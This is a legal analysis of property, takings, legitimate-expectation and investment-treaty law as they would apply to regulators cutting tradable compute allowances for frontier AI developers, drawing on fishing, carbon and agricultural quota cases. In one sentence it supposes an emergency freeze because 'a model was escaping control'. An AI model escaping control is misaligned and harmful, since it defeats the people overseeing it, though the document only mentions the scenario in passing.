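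In *Nollan v. California Coastal Commission* (1987), a couple wanted to replace their beachfront house, and the commission would grant a permit only if they let the public walk across their land. The Supreme Court held that the state had to pay for the path because the condition had little to do with any harm the house might cause. It added that building on your own land isn't a government benefit. In *Horne*, the government similarly argued that growers had agreed to hand over raisins by choosing to sell them. The Court replied that selling raisins isn't a special government benefit either, and contrasted raisins with dangerous pesticides.

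Frontier models seem closer to pesticides, since the case for licensing them is that they may be dangerous. A court would probably accept conditions closely tied to that danger, such as audits or a duty to surrender allowances. Requiring developers to waive all claims to compensation would be harder to defend, because the waiver would also cover government seizure of the chips. The allowance itself hardly raises the issue, since a developer that accepts a permit on limited terms gives up nothing it had before.

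The audits could lead to separate claims over trade secrets, because public disclosure destroys them. Companies could object to publishing the project descriptions that Larsen and Dean want, and even more to releasing safety research, as Lifland and colleagues propose. Musser expects AI developers to bring such cases, because copyright and patent law protect little of what makes their models valuable. Elon Musk's xAI sued California over a law that requires developers to publish general information about their training data. In March 2026 a federal judge refused to block the law while the case proceeded, because xAI hadn't shown that such general disclosures threatened any secret. xAI appealed.

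In the tobacco case, the appeals court struck down an entire Massachusetts ingredient-disclosure law that gave companies no way to claim compensation. The government did better in *Monsanto*, partly because Congress had set up arbitration to decide what companies should be paid for their data. Musser recommends a similar procedure for AI disclosure rules, because courts are less likely to strike down a statute that lets companies claim compensation.

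## Possessions and legitimate expectations in Britain and Europe

Suppose Ash, Birch and Cedar are British companies and a British regulator cuts the cap from 150 allowances to 105. The statute again states that an allowance is not property. That clause would probably defeat Ash's claim for compensation in the United States. It would not be enough in Europe, where courts decide whether something is a "possession" regardless of how the statute classifies it. Ash would still have to show that the cut was unfair, which is hard when the government has a serious safety reason for it.

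Ash could also argue that the regulator had promised not to cut. European courts call this a legitimate expectation. This claim is more dangerous for a regulator, because a court that accepts it can overturn the cut instead of awarding money.

### Stolen allowances

In January 2010 a fraudster used a phishing email to move 21,000 EU carbon allowances out of the account of Armstrong, a German maker of floor coverings. Winnington, an English trading company that took no part in the fraud, bought the allowances and immediately sold them on. Armstrong sued Winnington in the High Court in London. The allowances existed only as numbered entries in an electronic registry, so the judge in *Armstrong DLW GmbH v Winnington Networks Ltd* (2012) had to decide whether Armstrong had owned anything it could claim back.

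The judge used a three-part test from an earlier case about waste management licences, which InforMEA, a United Nations portal on environmental law, summarises. A statute must entitle the holder to avoid a fine, the statute must allow the holder to transfer that entitlement, and the entitlement must have value. The carbon allowances met all three conditions, so they were property, and Armstrong won a money judgment.

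Compute allowances would pass this test easily. A developer without enough of them pays a penalty, the scheme is partly meant to let developers sell them, and each one costs $30 million in the three-developer example. If a hacker stole the allowances in Cedar's account and sold them, Cedar could probably recover their value from a careless buyer.

Other British courts have reached similar results about fishing rights. One judge treated a fishing licence as property in an insolvency, and another accepted that a court could value a husband's quota in a divorce. As with the American peanut quotas, rulings between private parties don't decide what the state owes when it reduces a permit.

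### What counts as a possession

That question falls under the European Convention on Human Rights, a treaty that binds 46 countries, including Britain and every member of the EU. Article 1 of its first protocol contains three rules:

- Everyone, including a company, is entitled to the peaceful enjoyment of their possessions.
- The state may deprive someone of a possession only in the public interest and under conditions set by law.
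- The state may control how people use property in the general interest.

British courts apply the article under the Human Rights Act 1998, and a company that loses there can apply to the European Court of Human Rights in Strasbourg. The EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights protects property in similar terms and expressly requires fair compensation when someone is deprived of it.

Cases from Sweden brought licences under the article. In *Tre Traktörer v. Sweden* (1989), a company had lost its restaurant's alcohol licence. The Strasbourg court held that the company's economic interests in running the restaurant were possessions, because losing the licence had reduced the restaurant's value and goodwill. The company still lost its property claim. The court found that Sweden had controlled the use of the restaurant without taking it, and that the burden on the company was heavy but justified by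 Sweden's alcohol policy.

In *Fredin v. Sweden* (1991), a family had a permit to dig gravel on its land. Sweden changed its law in 1973 to let officials revoke permits more than ten years old without compensation. The family invested in the pit some years later, and officials revoked the permit in the 1980s. The Strasbourg court again found a control of use and no violation, because the family knew about the power to revoke when it invested and was given several years to close the pit. Timing mattered in the same way to Monsanto's claim in the United States. A compute developer that builds a data centre after the law allows cuts to allowances is in much the same position as the Fredins.

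English judges ask more simply whether the holder can sell the permit itself for money. By that test, milk quotas and some radio licences are possessions. In 2007 the Court of Appeal held that a doctor's place on the list of doctors allowed to practise in the National Health Service was not a possession, because the law stopped him from selling the goodwill of his practice. Ash's tradable allowances would therefore be possessions, but a licence to train frontier models that Ash can't sell probably would not be. Under *Tre Traktörer*, Ash could still claim that losing the licence had damaged the value of its business.

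The clause denying that allowances are property would still help the regulator a little. The Strasbourg court expects a licence holder to have had good reason to think the licence would last. If the original statute reserves a power to cut allowances, a holder can't reasonably expect the quantity to stay the same.

### How courts weigh a loss

The difference between depriving someone of a possession and controlling its use matters mainly for compensation. A state that deprives an owner must normally pay an amount reasonably related to the value of what it took. It can pay nothing only in exceptional circumstances. It doesn't normally have to pay for controlling use, even if the owner loses a great deal.

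Even a seizure can count as a control of use. When British customs officers seized smuggled gold coins, the Strasbourg court treated the seizure that way because it enforced an import ban. Confiscating Birch's allowances for hiding a training run would probably count as control for the same reason.

In either case, the court asks whether the state struck a fair balance between the public interest and the owner's rights. The Court of Appeal in London reviewed the leading cases in *L1T FM Holdings Limited, R (on the application of) v Chancellor* (2025). British judges ask whether the aim is important enough, whether the measure helps to achieve it, whether a less intrusive measure would work, and whether the benefit outweighs the harm to the owner. They allow the government a wide margin of judgement on national security and on economic and social policy.

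The compensation that a fair balance requires therefore varies a lot. In an Armenian case, the state offered a farming family about €470 for land it wanted for a copper mine. This was the estimated market price plus 15 per cent, but the Strasbourg court found it inadequate because the family lived off the land. In a Latvian case about land in the port of Riga, the court accepted that the owners could receive much less than market value, partly because they had invested nothing in the land. It still found against Latvia, which had paid them only a tiny fraction of the land's official value. A developer that received its allowances free would have a weaker claim to compensation than one that had paid for them at auction.

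The legal analysis also depends on how the regulator makes the cut. If the allowances are share-based, Ash keeps its third of a smaller total, which looks like a control of use. It may not even be an interference, since Ash never had a right to a particular number of allowances. But if the regulator deletes allowances that Ash bought at auction and gives no refund, a court could well call that a deprivation, because Ash has lost a specific thing it paid for. The regulator would then have to explain why it paid nothing.

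A very deep cut can also entitle the holder to compensation. *Mott, Regina (on The Application of) v The Environment Agency and Another* (2015) concerned a man who made his living by catching salmon in 650 fixed baskets. The Environment Agency limited each fishery to roughly the average catch of the least productive one, so he got the same allocation as hobbyists with 50 baskets or fewer. In 2018 the Supreme Court held that he was entitled to compensation. The limit had removed at least 95 per cent of the benefit of his right, which made it closer to a deprivation of property than to a control of its use, and the agency had not considered how severely it affected him.

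Three annual cuts of 60 per cent would remove almost 94 per cent of Ash's compute. The regulator could reply that the cuts apply equally to every developer. It could also argue that they only offset better algorithms, so Ash can do as much useful work with its remaining allowances as it could with the original ones. This second reply seems strong, because the cap would then only have stopped Ash from growing, but it works only if the regulator has estimated algorithmic progress correctly.

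### Moving unused fishing quota

The British case closest to tightening a cap concerned a small transfer of fishing rights. EU fisheries policy gave Britain an annual catch limit for each fish stock, and from 1999 the government divided it using "fixed quota allocation units". Despite the name, a unit was a share of each year's limit rather than a fixed amount of fish. Officials had calculated each boat's units from its catches between 1994 and 1996. Fishermen bought and sold units, often through arrangements outside the official rules. A minister told Parliament in 1999 that the trade was probably worth over £1 billion.

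In February 2012 the environment department, Defra, decided to move some fishing quota units from the organisations that mostly represented larger boats to the fleet of boats under ten metres. It took only quota that the organisations had consistently failed to use. For each stock, officials found the year between 2007 and 2010 in which the least quota had gone unused, and took 80 per cent of that amount. After appeals, the transfer came to 7,901 units, or 0.4 per cent of what the English organisations held. Defra paid nothing for the units, which a valuer for the industry put at about £1.4 million, and the organisations sued.

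In *United Kingdom Association of Fish Producer Organisations v Secretary of State* (2013), Mr Justice Cranston of the High Court held that the units were possessions. Defra had argued that a unit was only a measuring tool and gave its holder no more than a hope of future quota. The judge found that there was a real trade in units, even if it was "built very much of sand". Banks accepted units as security, the tax authorities taxed the gains, and officials had repeatedly recognised the trade by updating their records to match private sales. A compute regulator would find it even harder to deny that its allowances were possessions, because it would have created the market deliberately.

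The organisations lost anyway, because the judge found that Defra had not interfered with the possession. A unit gave no right to a specific amount of fish, and the annual limit could fall to zero. The fishermen had also not used, swapped or leased the quota that Defra moved, so the judge considered the £1.4 million valuation purely theoretical. He added that any interference would have been justified, since Defra had consulted widely, filtered the data carefully and allowed appeals.

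His reasoning about unused quota would help a compute regulator that had initially issued too many allowances and wanted to withdraw the surplus. New Zealand paid to remove a similar surplus when it bought back snapper quota that fishermen were not using. But in the three-developer example all 150 allowances are in use, so a cut to 105 would take away allowances that the holders need. The regulator would have to rely on the judge's other point, that a share carries no right to a fixed amount, and it could not make that argument if each allowance were for a fixed quantity.

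A regulator can also take back allowances that it should never have issued. In 2012 Luxembourg gave the steelmaker ArcelorMittal 81,073 carbon allowances for a plant where the company had suspended operations a few months earlier. The government later demanded 80,922 of them back without compensation. In *ArcelorMittal Rodange and Schifflange* (2017) the European Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, held that EU law allowed this if the company had closed the plant and failed to report it in time. The court reasoned that wrongly issued allowances were never valid, so taking them back was not an expropriation. If Birch had obtained extra allowances by exaggerating its past use, an EU regulator could probably recover them too. The ruling would not support cutting allowances that Birch had obtained honestly.

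### A forced sale on national security grounds

The *L1T* case is better evidence of how British judges would treat a cut made for safety reasons. In January 2021 LetterOne, an investment group founded by Russian businessmen, paid £100 for a dormant company and began turning it into a broadband provider called Upp. LetterOne eventually invested £143.7 million and planned to hold the company until at least 2028. In December 2022 the government ordered LetterOne to sell Upp because the Russian state might pressure the group's ultimate owners to gain influence over the network. LetterOne sold Upp to Virgin Media O2 in September 2023.

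LetterOne argued that it had received less than fair market value because every bidder knew it had to sell. It asked for the difference, but not for the return of its investment or for lost profits.

The Court of Appeal rejected the claim in November 2025. It saw force in the view that the order controlled who could own the company and did not deprive LetterOne of property. But even assuming a deprivation, it found that the government owed nothing more. LetterOne had chosen its buyer, subject to the security conditions, and kept the proceeds. The government's wide discretion on national security covered the amount of compensation as well as the decision to order the sale. Parliament had not included a compensation scheme in the National Security and Investment Act 2021, though it had for some earlier nationalisations. Estimating a fair price would also have been slow and complicated, and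 could have delayed the sale.

The judges gave weight to a section of the Act that allows the government to offer financial assistance, because it could relieve hardship. Zar (2025), in *Court Of Appeal Clarifies Compensation Rights*, notes that the government had not granted any assistance under that section since the Act came into force. A compute statute with a similar power might therefore be easier to defend even if the government never used it. LetterOne made its purchase before the Act came into force, but the Act covered purchases made from the day after ministers introduced the bill, on the theory that the bill had given investors fair notice. Parliament could use the same method to stop developers from rushing to buy chips while it debated a compute cap.

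Ash's claim would be weaker than LetterOne's in one respect, because a share-based cut in the three-developer example raises the market value of Ash's holding even though it leaves Ash worse off. A claim for lost market value, like LetterOne's, would therefore be worth nothing. But if the regulator deleted allowances that Ash had bought, Ash could distinguish its case from LetterOne's, because LetterOne received a sale price.

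The risk in LetterOne's case came from its own ultimate owners, whereas Ash may be a careful developer that has to cut back because the industry as a whole is dangerous. Zar thinks the guidance on compensation is limited to national security. A government that wanted the same treatment for a compute cap would need to show that the cap addressed a national security risk, such as models that could help someone attack the power grid.

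### Legitimate expectation in English law

English courts sometimes make a public body keep a promise. The leading case is *R v North and East Devon Health Authority, ex parte Coughlan* (1999). A health authority had moved Pamela Coughlan and several other severely disabled patients to a new nursing home, promising that they could live there for as long as they chose. Five years later it decided to close the home because it was too expensive. The Court of Appeal held the closure unlawful because the authority had made a specific promise to a few people about something very important to them, and saving money was not an overriding reason to break it.

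Mr Justice Cranston set out the current rules on legitimate expectations in the fishing case. The promise must be clear, unambiguous and free of any relevant qualification. Courts ask how the people who received it would reasonably have understood it. A claimant need not always have relied on the promise, though reliance helps and may be necessary when the subject is broad national policy. The group that received the promise is usually small, although about 2,000 taxi owners and operators in Trinidad once succeeded. A public body may still break its promise if it takes the promise into account, has a good enough public reason, and acts proportionately in breaking it. Courts are more likely to accept a change that comes with a warning or a transition period.

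A policy does not become a promise just because it has existed for a long time. In 2006 the government abolished a discretionary scheme for compensating victims of miscarriages of justice, with immediate effect. Solicitors challenged the abolition and lost, because nobody had told them that the scheme would continue.

The fishing organisations had much more to rely on. When the government announced the unit system in 1998, it said that fishermen would not lose future quota by catching less. Later official papers described the units as guaranteeing a fixed percentage of Britain's quota. Ministers told Parliament in 1999 that the doctrine of legitimate expectation protected fishermen's interests. In 2007 a minister said the government had not taken back quota from boats that it paid to stop fishing because "the quota is not ours to take back."

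The judge found no clear promise in any of this. Most of the statements only described how the system worked. The official rules, which the government reissued every year, left quota to ministers' discretion and let them depart from the rules if necessary. He thought the 2007 remark looked like an unscripted answer to an opposition politician. Thirteen years of consistent practice did not amount to a promise that the system would never change, and the fishermen had conceded that the government could abolish it for the future. He was also unimpressed by the assurance that legitimate expectation would protect them, since it was unclear what they could expect from it.

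Even if there had been a promise, the judge would have allowed Defra to break it, because fisheries management is a contentious area of national policy and Defra had a sensible aim and a careful method. Compute policy would be at least as contentious, so a court would probably allow a regulator similar freedom.

### Legitimate expectation in EU law

EU law has its own version of the doctrine of legitimate expectations, which would apply to a compute scheme set up by the EU or by a member state acting under EU law. To rely on it, a company must have received precise, unconditional and consistent assurances from an authorised and reliable source. The claim fails if a prudent and circumspect trader could have foreseen the change. Even if the company meets both conditions, an overriding public interest can defeat its claim.

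The last point could matter a great deal in an emergency. In the 1990s the European Commission banned imports of fish products from Japan on health grounds while some shipments were at sea. An importer argued that the Commission should have let those shipments in, but the Court of Justice held that protecting public health could justify a ban without an exception for them. By the same reasoning, a regulator that froze compute because a model was escaping control would probably not have to let Ash finish a training run it had already started.

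In *Poland v Parliament and Council* (2018), Poland relied partly on legitimate expectations to challenge the EU carbon market's reserve, which withholds allowances from auctions when companies have saved too many. The Commission had proposed starting the reserve in 2021, but a 2015 law started it in 2019. Poland argued that the European Council, the meeting of the EU's heads of government, had settled on 2021. According to the Climate Litigation Database, the court found that the European Council had not mentioned that date, and it also rejected Poland's arguments about legitimate expectations and proportionality. A prudent carbon trader had little ground for complaint, because officials had been discussing the surplus for years, the law gave more than three years' notice, and the reserve took no allowances from any company's account.

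Claims based on legitimate expectations rarely succeed, but one did over the milk quotas of the 1980s. The EU had paid farmers to stop selling milk for five years to reduce a surplus. It then based each farmer's quota on sales in a year when those farmers were selling none, so they received no quota. In *von Deetzen* (1988), the Court of Justice held that a farmer who had accepted the EU's offer could legitimately expect not to suffer for it afterwards.

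A compute regulator could easily make the same mistake. If it paid Birch to suspend frontier training for a year and then based everyone's allowances on that year's use, Birch would have an excellent legal claim.

Farmers had less success when they tried to treat quotas as assets. A second von Deetzen case, in 1991, concerned a rule that took back the special quota that farmers like him had since received if they sold or leased the farm. In *Bostock* (1994), a tenant farmer wanted payment for the quota that passed to his landlord when his tenancy ended. The court ruled against both men, holding that the right to property does not include a right to sell, for profit, an advantage that the market regime has created and that does not come from the person's own assets or work.

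English judges have nonetheless called milk quotas possessions, because farmers could in practice sell them. The EU rulings would help a regulator most against developers that received free allowances and sought compensation for losing the chance to sell them. A developer that bought its allowances at auction could answer that it had paid for them with its own money.

### Three statements a regulator might make

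Whether a statement creates a protected expectation depends heavily on its wording. The examples in the table are invented.

| Statement | Wording that probably creates no protected expectation | Wording that might create one |
|---|---|---|
| Published ten-year cap path | "The cap is expected to follow this path, subject to annual review." | "The regulator will not set the cap below this path before 2037." |
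| Minister's speech | "We want developers in Britain to have certainty." | "Each of the three licensed developers will keep 50 allowances a year until 2030." |
| Licence condition | "The holder may use 50 units a year. The regulator may vary this number." | "The holder may use 50 units a year until 31 December 2030." |

A cap path with an annual review resembles the fishing rules, which also warned that officials might depart from them. When Italy changed its support for solar power, the European Court of Justice (2019) accepted that a state could reduce or withdraw published payments, and left the Italian courts to check the facts. But a promise never to go below the path would be much clearer than anything the fishermen had. Only three companies would have received that promise, and they could show they had borrowed to build data centres because of it. The regulator would then need strong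 evidence of danger to justify a lower cap, and a court might ask why it had not given more notice.

Parliament can change a cap path set in an Act of Parliament. Legitimate expectation binds ministers and regulators but not Parliament. A court could still declare that the new Act violated the right to possessions, but the Act would remain in force.

A minister's speech is usually too general, and addressed to too many people, to create a legitimate expectation. Private remarks often fail to create one too. Before LetterOne bought the broadband company, a senior official told its representatives that she "could not imagine" the government reviewing the investment. By the time of the appeal, both sides agreed that this had created no legitimate expectation. The sentence about 50 allowances is riskier because it includes a number, a date and the companies that will benefit. If officials repeated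 it in letters to persuade those companies to build in Britain, the case would begin to resemble Coughlan's. The regulator could reply that the statute gives it, not the minister, the power to set allowances. That might be enough in EU law, which requires the assurance to come from an authorised source.

A licence condition creates the strongest expectation, because it appears in an official document addressed to one company. If the condition fixes 50 units until 2030 and no law lets the regulator vary it, Ash may not need the doctrine of legitimate expectations, because any change would be unlawful anyway. Officials can vary, suspend or revoke British fishing licences when that seems necessary or expedient for regulating fishing. A similar power over compute licences would greatly weaken Ash's claim, as the power to revoke old gravel permits weakened the Fredins' claim. Once Ash's licence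 expired, the regulator would probably not have to offer the same terms again, even if it had renewed them for years.

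## Claims by foreign investors

A legislature can change the domestic law on which Ash has relied so far, but if Ash has a foreign owner, that owner may be able to bring a claim under an investment treaty. Governments have signed more than two thousand of these treaties, and most let an investor from one country bring a claim against the other country's government before a panel of arbitrators, outside that government's courts. In this process, called investor-state arbitration, investors usually claim that the government expropriated an investment without paying for it, or denied it "fair and equitable treatment", a vague standard that tribunals have applied to arbitrary conduct and broken promises. An investor that wins normally gets money, and the law stays in place. The tribunal can hear the claim only if the investor owns something that the treaty counts as an investment.

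### Koch's cancelled allowances

Ontario opened its carbon market in January 2017 and linked it to California's and Quebec's a year later. Koch Supply & Trading, a Delaware subsidiary of the American conglomerate Koch Industries, registered as a trader, with no emissions of its own to cover. The *Award* (2024) in a later arbitration at ICSID, the World Bank's arbitration centre, records that Koch successfully bid for $30.2 million of allowances at the three governments' joint auction on 15 May 2018.

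The purchase was risky because Ontario's Progressive Conservatives had promised since November 2017 to dismantle the market. They won the election on 7 June, and the allowances reached Koch's Ontario account four days later. Koch planned to move them to its California account, but on 15 June the incoming premier, Doug Ford, announced that he would end the scheme. California and Quebec blocked transfers from Ontario that evening to protect their own markets, so Koch could not move its allowances, including some that California and Quebec had issued.

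Ontario's new government banned trading from 3 July and introduced a repeal bill later that month. ICAP's *Cap-and-Trade Cancellation Act passed by Ontario* (2018) reports that legislators passed the bill by 74 votes to 42, after an amendment that widened compensation.

Under the Government of Ontario's *Cap and Trade Cancellation Act, 2018* (2018), the province retired enough allowances from each company's account to cover its past emissions, then cancelled the rest. Companies could seek compensation for the cancelled allowances, except any free ones beyond what they had needed. For example, a factory that held 100 allowances and had emitted 60 tonnes would have 40 cancelled. If it had received 20 allowances free, it could seek compensation for all 40. If it had received 80 free, 20 more than it needed, it could seek compensation for only 20. A compute regulator could use a similar formula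 to refund what developers had spent on allowances without paying for surplus free ones.

Ontario paid no compensation for allowances dated 2021. It also excluded several groups of companies, including fuel distributors and traders such as Koch. According to Mondaq's *Ontario Introduces Legislation To Cancel The Cap And Trade Program*, the distributors had probably recovered their costs from customers. The Act barred lawsuits over the repeal, dismissed any that had already begun, and barred proceedings to enforce an order from a foreign tribunal.

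Ontario refused Koch's request for compensation in March 2019. Koch then used the North American Free Trade Agreement (NAFTA), under which a province's statute could not stop a claim against Canada. It filed a claim for about $31.3 million in December 2020. A new trade agreement had already replaced NAFTA, but according to the Climate Litigation Database, Koch relied on a provision for "legacy investments" made under the old one. The period for filing such claims has since ended, so an American trader in Koch's position could not bring the same claim against Canada today.

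### Why the tribunal did not hear the claim

Koch relied on two kinds of asset that NAFTA listed as investments: property, and "interests" that arise from committing capital to economic activity in the host country.

NAFTA did not define property, so the tribunal looked to the law of Ontario. No court there had decided whether an emissions allowance was property, and the 2016 statute that created the allowances did not settle the question. Experts for both sides agreed that property requires exclusive control, and the tribunal examined how Canadian judges had applied that idea. The Supreme Court had treated a fishing licence as property in a bankruptcy, but only because the bankruptcy statute defined property very broadly. In 2018 a federal appeals court refused to compensate crab fishermen for reduced quotas, because the fisheries minister had wide discretion over the quotas. An Ontario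 court had held that an internet domain name was property, because its holder could exclude others from using it.

Ontario had kept much control over its allowances. The minister could cancel them in circumstances set by regulation, and officials could restrict a company's account or, in some cases, remove allowances without notice. Section 70 of the 2016 statute denied compensation for any removal. Koch's expert argued that nobody would bother to deny compensation for something that wasn't property. The tribunal instead took the section as evidence that holders had never had exclusive control. It declined to follow the English ruling on Armstrong's stolen carbon allowances because the English tests did not include exclusive control. It called the property question "a very close case".

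Koch's second argument was weaker because the company ran its trading from the United States, and its only presence in Ontario was a local representative whom the rules required it to appoint. It mostly moved the allowances to California for resale. The tribunal considered this cross-border trade, which NAFTA did not protect as an investment. Koch replied that Ontario had received its money and spent it on green projects in the province, but the tribunal held that this was not enough. Kwan, Gao and Ma (2024), in *The Implications of Koch v. Canada for Emissions Trading Schemes*, add that the tribunal found no qualifying investment by the parent company either.

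Global Affairs Canada's summary, *NAFTA*, records that the three arbitrators were unanimous. Because they had no jurisdiction, they did not decide whether Ontario had treated Koch fairly. But they criticised how the province ended the scheme and its refusal to pay traders, which they thought might discourage companies from joining efforts against climate change.

The award helps a compute regulator, but it has limits. The arbitrators confined their reasoning to NAFTA and the evidence before them, and another tribunal applying English law could well decide that a tradable allowance is property. A foreign developer that had built a data centre would also have the local presence that Koch lacked. Section 70, which was in the law before Koch bought anything, helped Canada most. The much harsher clauses in the repeal Act did not affect the result.

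### Spain's solar subsidies

Two awards against Spain show how tribunals judge fairness once they have jurisdiction. In 2007 Spain offered solar plants decades of high prices for their electricity. Investors built far more plants than the government had expected, and the subsidies became very expensive.

In 2010 Spain limited the number of hours a year, and the number of years, for which solar plants could receive the high price. Two foreign shareholders in a solar company claimed that the limits violated their legitimate expectations. In *Charanne v. Spain* (2016), a majority of the tribunal rejected the claim. It held that a general regulation is not a specific commitment to each investor, and that investors had notice from Spanish court rulings that the rules could change. The state still had to act reasonably, proportionately and in the public interest, and the majority found that it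 had. One arbitrator dissented, arguing that rules designed to attract a limited group of investors can create a protected expectation without any individual promise.

In 2013 and 2014 Spain went much further. It abolished the old system and paid existing plants according to the costs of a hypothetical efficient plant, whatever they had spent. Eiser, a British investment fund, had put about €126 million into three solar plants, and the change destroyed nearly all of that investment's value. In *Eiser v. Spain* (2017), the tribunal awarded it €128 million. The tribunal accepted that Spain could change its subsidies, but held that fair and equitable treatment protects investors from a fundamental change to the rules they relied on when they built. A committee annulled the award in 2020 because an arbitrator had not disclosed his ties to Eiser's damages experts. The committee did not reject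 the tribunal's reasoning on fair treatment, and other investors have won awards over the same reforms.

The two results are compatible because Charanne's owners complained about an adjustment within a system, while Eiser complained that Spain had replaced the system. A compute cap that fell each year by a published formula would look more like Charanne, even if it fell by 60 per cent, because developers would have known about the formula when they invested. A sudden decision to abolish the allowances of developers that had just built data centres would look more like Eiser.

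Both claims relied on the Energy Charter Treaty, which covers energy investments and so would probably not protect a data centre. Many other treaties contain a similar fairness clause. However, the Court of Justice has held since 2018 that investors from one EU member state may not use this kind of arbitration against another member state. A French company that owned a data centre in Germany would have to rely on the protection that courts there give to possessions and legitimate expectations.

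### A Korean-owned data centre

Suppose Birch is an American company with a Korean parent and a data centre in Texas. The regulator makes the same 30 per cent cut as before, which reduces Birch's free allowances from 50 to 35. The parent could bring a claim under the US-South Korea trade agreement, which took effect in 2012.

Unlike NAFTA, this agreement lists licences and permits as examples of investments, but a footnote excludes any that create no rights protected by domestic law. If the compute statute reserved a power to cut allowances, the government could cite the American fishing cases, in which holders lost because their permits were revocable. The allowances might then fall outside this agreement, as Koch's fell outside NAFTA.

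Even if the allowances had no protection, the parent's shares in Birch, the building and the chips would be investments. The parent could argue that the cut had made them less valuable, so the tribunal would have to consider the merits. This is the biggest difference from Koch's case, since Koch had nothing in Ontario except allowances and a representative.

An expropriation claim would probably fail at first. Tribunals usually require the investor to lose nearly all the value or control of its investment, and Birch would lose only about a fifth of the value it gets from its compute each year. Three annual cuts of 60 per cent would be much more serious, particularly under a cap on all computing.

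Birch's fairness claim would be harder to win than Eiser's, because the agreement with Korea ties fair and equitable treatment to the minimum standard in customary international law. Governments generally read that standard as barring only extreme conduct, such as a plainly arbitrary decision or a denial of justice. The claim would be stronger if a cabinet secretary had written to Birch promising it 50 allowances a year until 2035 to persuade it to build in Texas. Evidence that the regulator had cut Birch's allowances but not those of an American rival would also help, since the agreement requires the government to treat Korean investors no worse than its own in similar circumstances.

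### Security and public welfare

Many treaties let a government protect its essential security interests, but the wording varies. In 2005 Devas, an Indian company with foreign shareholders, agreed to lease capacity on two Indian satellites. The government cancelled the deal in 2011, citing military needs among other reasons. Shareholders from Mauritius and Germany brought separate claims under different treaties. The first tribunal held that the security exception covered 60 per cent of the radio spectrum, the part reserved for military use, and that India had expropriated the rest. The second tribunal applied a treaty that allowed only measures "necessary" for security, and rejected India's security defence completely.

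Cuts to compute allowances raise the same problem of mixed purposes. A government that cut allowances because models could help someone attack its power grid would have a strong security argument. If it also wanted to save electricity or protect jobs, a tribunal might accept that argument for only part of the cut.

The agreement with Korea gives the state much more freedom. It allows measures that a government itself considers necessary for its essential security, and a footnote requires the tribunal to accept the exception once the government invokes it. The United States could therefore defeat the claim by Birch's parent, however weak the evidence of danger. Using the exception for an ordinary annual cut would harm the United States diplomatically, and Korea could also use the exception against American investors.

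The agreement also provides that non-discriminatory measures to protect health, safety or the environment are not indirect expropriations, except in rare cases, such as when a measure is extremely severe for its purpose. A safety cap on compute should qualify, but the provision does not cover claims of unfair treatment. A Canadian mining company, Eco Oro, relied on a similar gap after Colombia banned mining in a high-altitude wetland. In 2021 a tribunal found that the ban was legitimate environmental regulation and not an expropriation, but that Colombia had still treated the company unfairly by acting inconsistently for years. The treaty's environmental exception did not remove the duty to compensate. The tribunal later awarded no damages because Eco Oro had not proved its loss.

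### What a state can do in advance

A government that plans a compute scheme could exclude allowances from the definition of investment in new treaties, and exclude cuts to the cap from arbitration. The CPTPP, a trans-Pacific trade agreement, sets a precedent by letting governments refuse arbitration over tobacco controls. If a treaty excluded only allowances, investors could still bring claims over their data centres, so the wording should also cover cuts to the cap.

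Older treaties take longer to change. Both governments have to agree to an amendment, and a government that withdraws must often keep protecting existing investments for another ten or twenty years. A state with many old treaties should therefore check which ones protect the owners of its licensed developers before it issues the first allowances.

It should also announce the scheme early and warn publicly that the cap will fall. This would make it harder for Ash to gain treaty protection by acquiring a foreign parent just before a cut. In 2011 the tobacco company Philip Morris moved ownership of its Australian business to a Hong Kong company, which could use a treaty with Australia, and then challenged the country's plain-packaging law. The tribunal dismissed the case in 2015 as an abuse of rights, because the company had reorganised when the dispute was already foreseeable.

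The government also needs to control what its officials offer to foreign companies. Agreements to attract large investments sometimes contain a stabilisation clause, in which the state promises to exempt the project from later changes in the law or to pay for their effects. Some treaties let an investor take a breach of such an agreement straight to arbitration. If an economic development agency offered Birch's parent this clause to win a data centre, it could undo much of the protection that the legislature wrote into the allowance statute.

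## Why holders are often paid anyway, and how to draft for later cuts

Legislatures often compensate permit holders even when no court would order it. By the time the Federal Circuit ruled in 2005 that owners of American peanut quotas had no right to compensation, Congress had been paying them for three years, at a total cost of about $1.3 billion. A government that wants to cut compute allowances cheaply therefore has to prepare for political pressure from holders as well as lawsuits.

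### The transitional gains trap

In *The Transitional Gains Trap* (1975), the economist Gordon Tullock explained why schemes that protect an industry are hard to end. The first companies to hold permits make a large gain. Later owners buy permits at prices that include all the future profit, so they do no better than they would in any other business, and they lose heavily if the government ends the scheme.

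Suppose the regulator had given Cedar a permanent right to one allowance a year, which Cedar could rent out for $30 million a year. An investor who wanted a 10 per cent annual return would pay about $300 million for that right, and would then earn only what it could have earned elsewhere. If the government abolishes the scheme, the investor loses $300 million and Cedar keeps its windfall.

This can happen whatever the law calls the permit, because buyers pay for the income they expect from it. British fishermen built a trade in quota units worth perhaps £1 billion under rules that guaranteed them no fixed amount of fish.

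Even when a scheme is phased out gradually, holders could lose a great deal before the public gains much. The economist John Kay pointed out in *Nobody wins when there are too few taxis* (2004) that nobody would want to buy an asset that is certain to lose value. Dublin, which had too few taxis, gave new licences to its existing operators, who could sell them to newcomers. Kay thought this reduced the problem without removing it. A compute cap that falls by a known formula from its first day largely avoids the problem, because buyers know from the start that the cap will fall.

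### Peanuts and tobacco

In 1996 opponents of the peanut quota programme lost a vote in the House of Representatives on their proposed changes by three votes, and their later amendments also failed, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Peanut Program*. By 2002 trade agreements were letting in cheaper foreign peanuts, and Congress offered quota owners 55 cents per pound of quota, along with new subsidies for growers. *The Post-Buyout Experience* (Dohlman, Foreman and Da Pra, 2009) cites an estimate that 55 cents equalled 24 years of average rent on a pound of quota. The money came from the federal budget, and most of the roughly 75,000 recipients grew no peanuts. Some owners still sued, arguing that the payment was less than their quotas were worth.

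US tobacco quotas are closer to what a compute regulator would face, because the Department of Agriculture was already cutting them. Each year it set a national total to match expected demand and divided it among owners by share, so it could lower the total without buying quota back. Between 1996 and 2004 the quotas for the two main types of tobacco fell by 54 and 47 per cent.

Tobacco farmers received money anyway. *Tobacco Farmer Assistance* (Womach 2004) reports that cigarette manufacturers pledged $5.15 billion over 12 years and that Congress approved about $850 million in four rounds of payments. The cuts also made the remaining quota more expensive to rent, just as a tighter cap raises the price of an allowance in the three-developer example.

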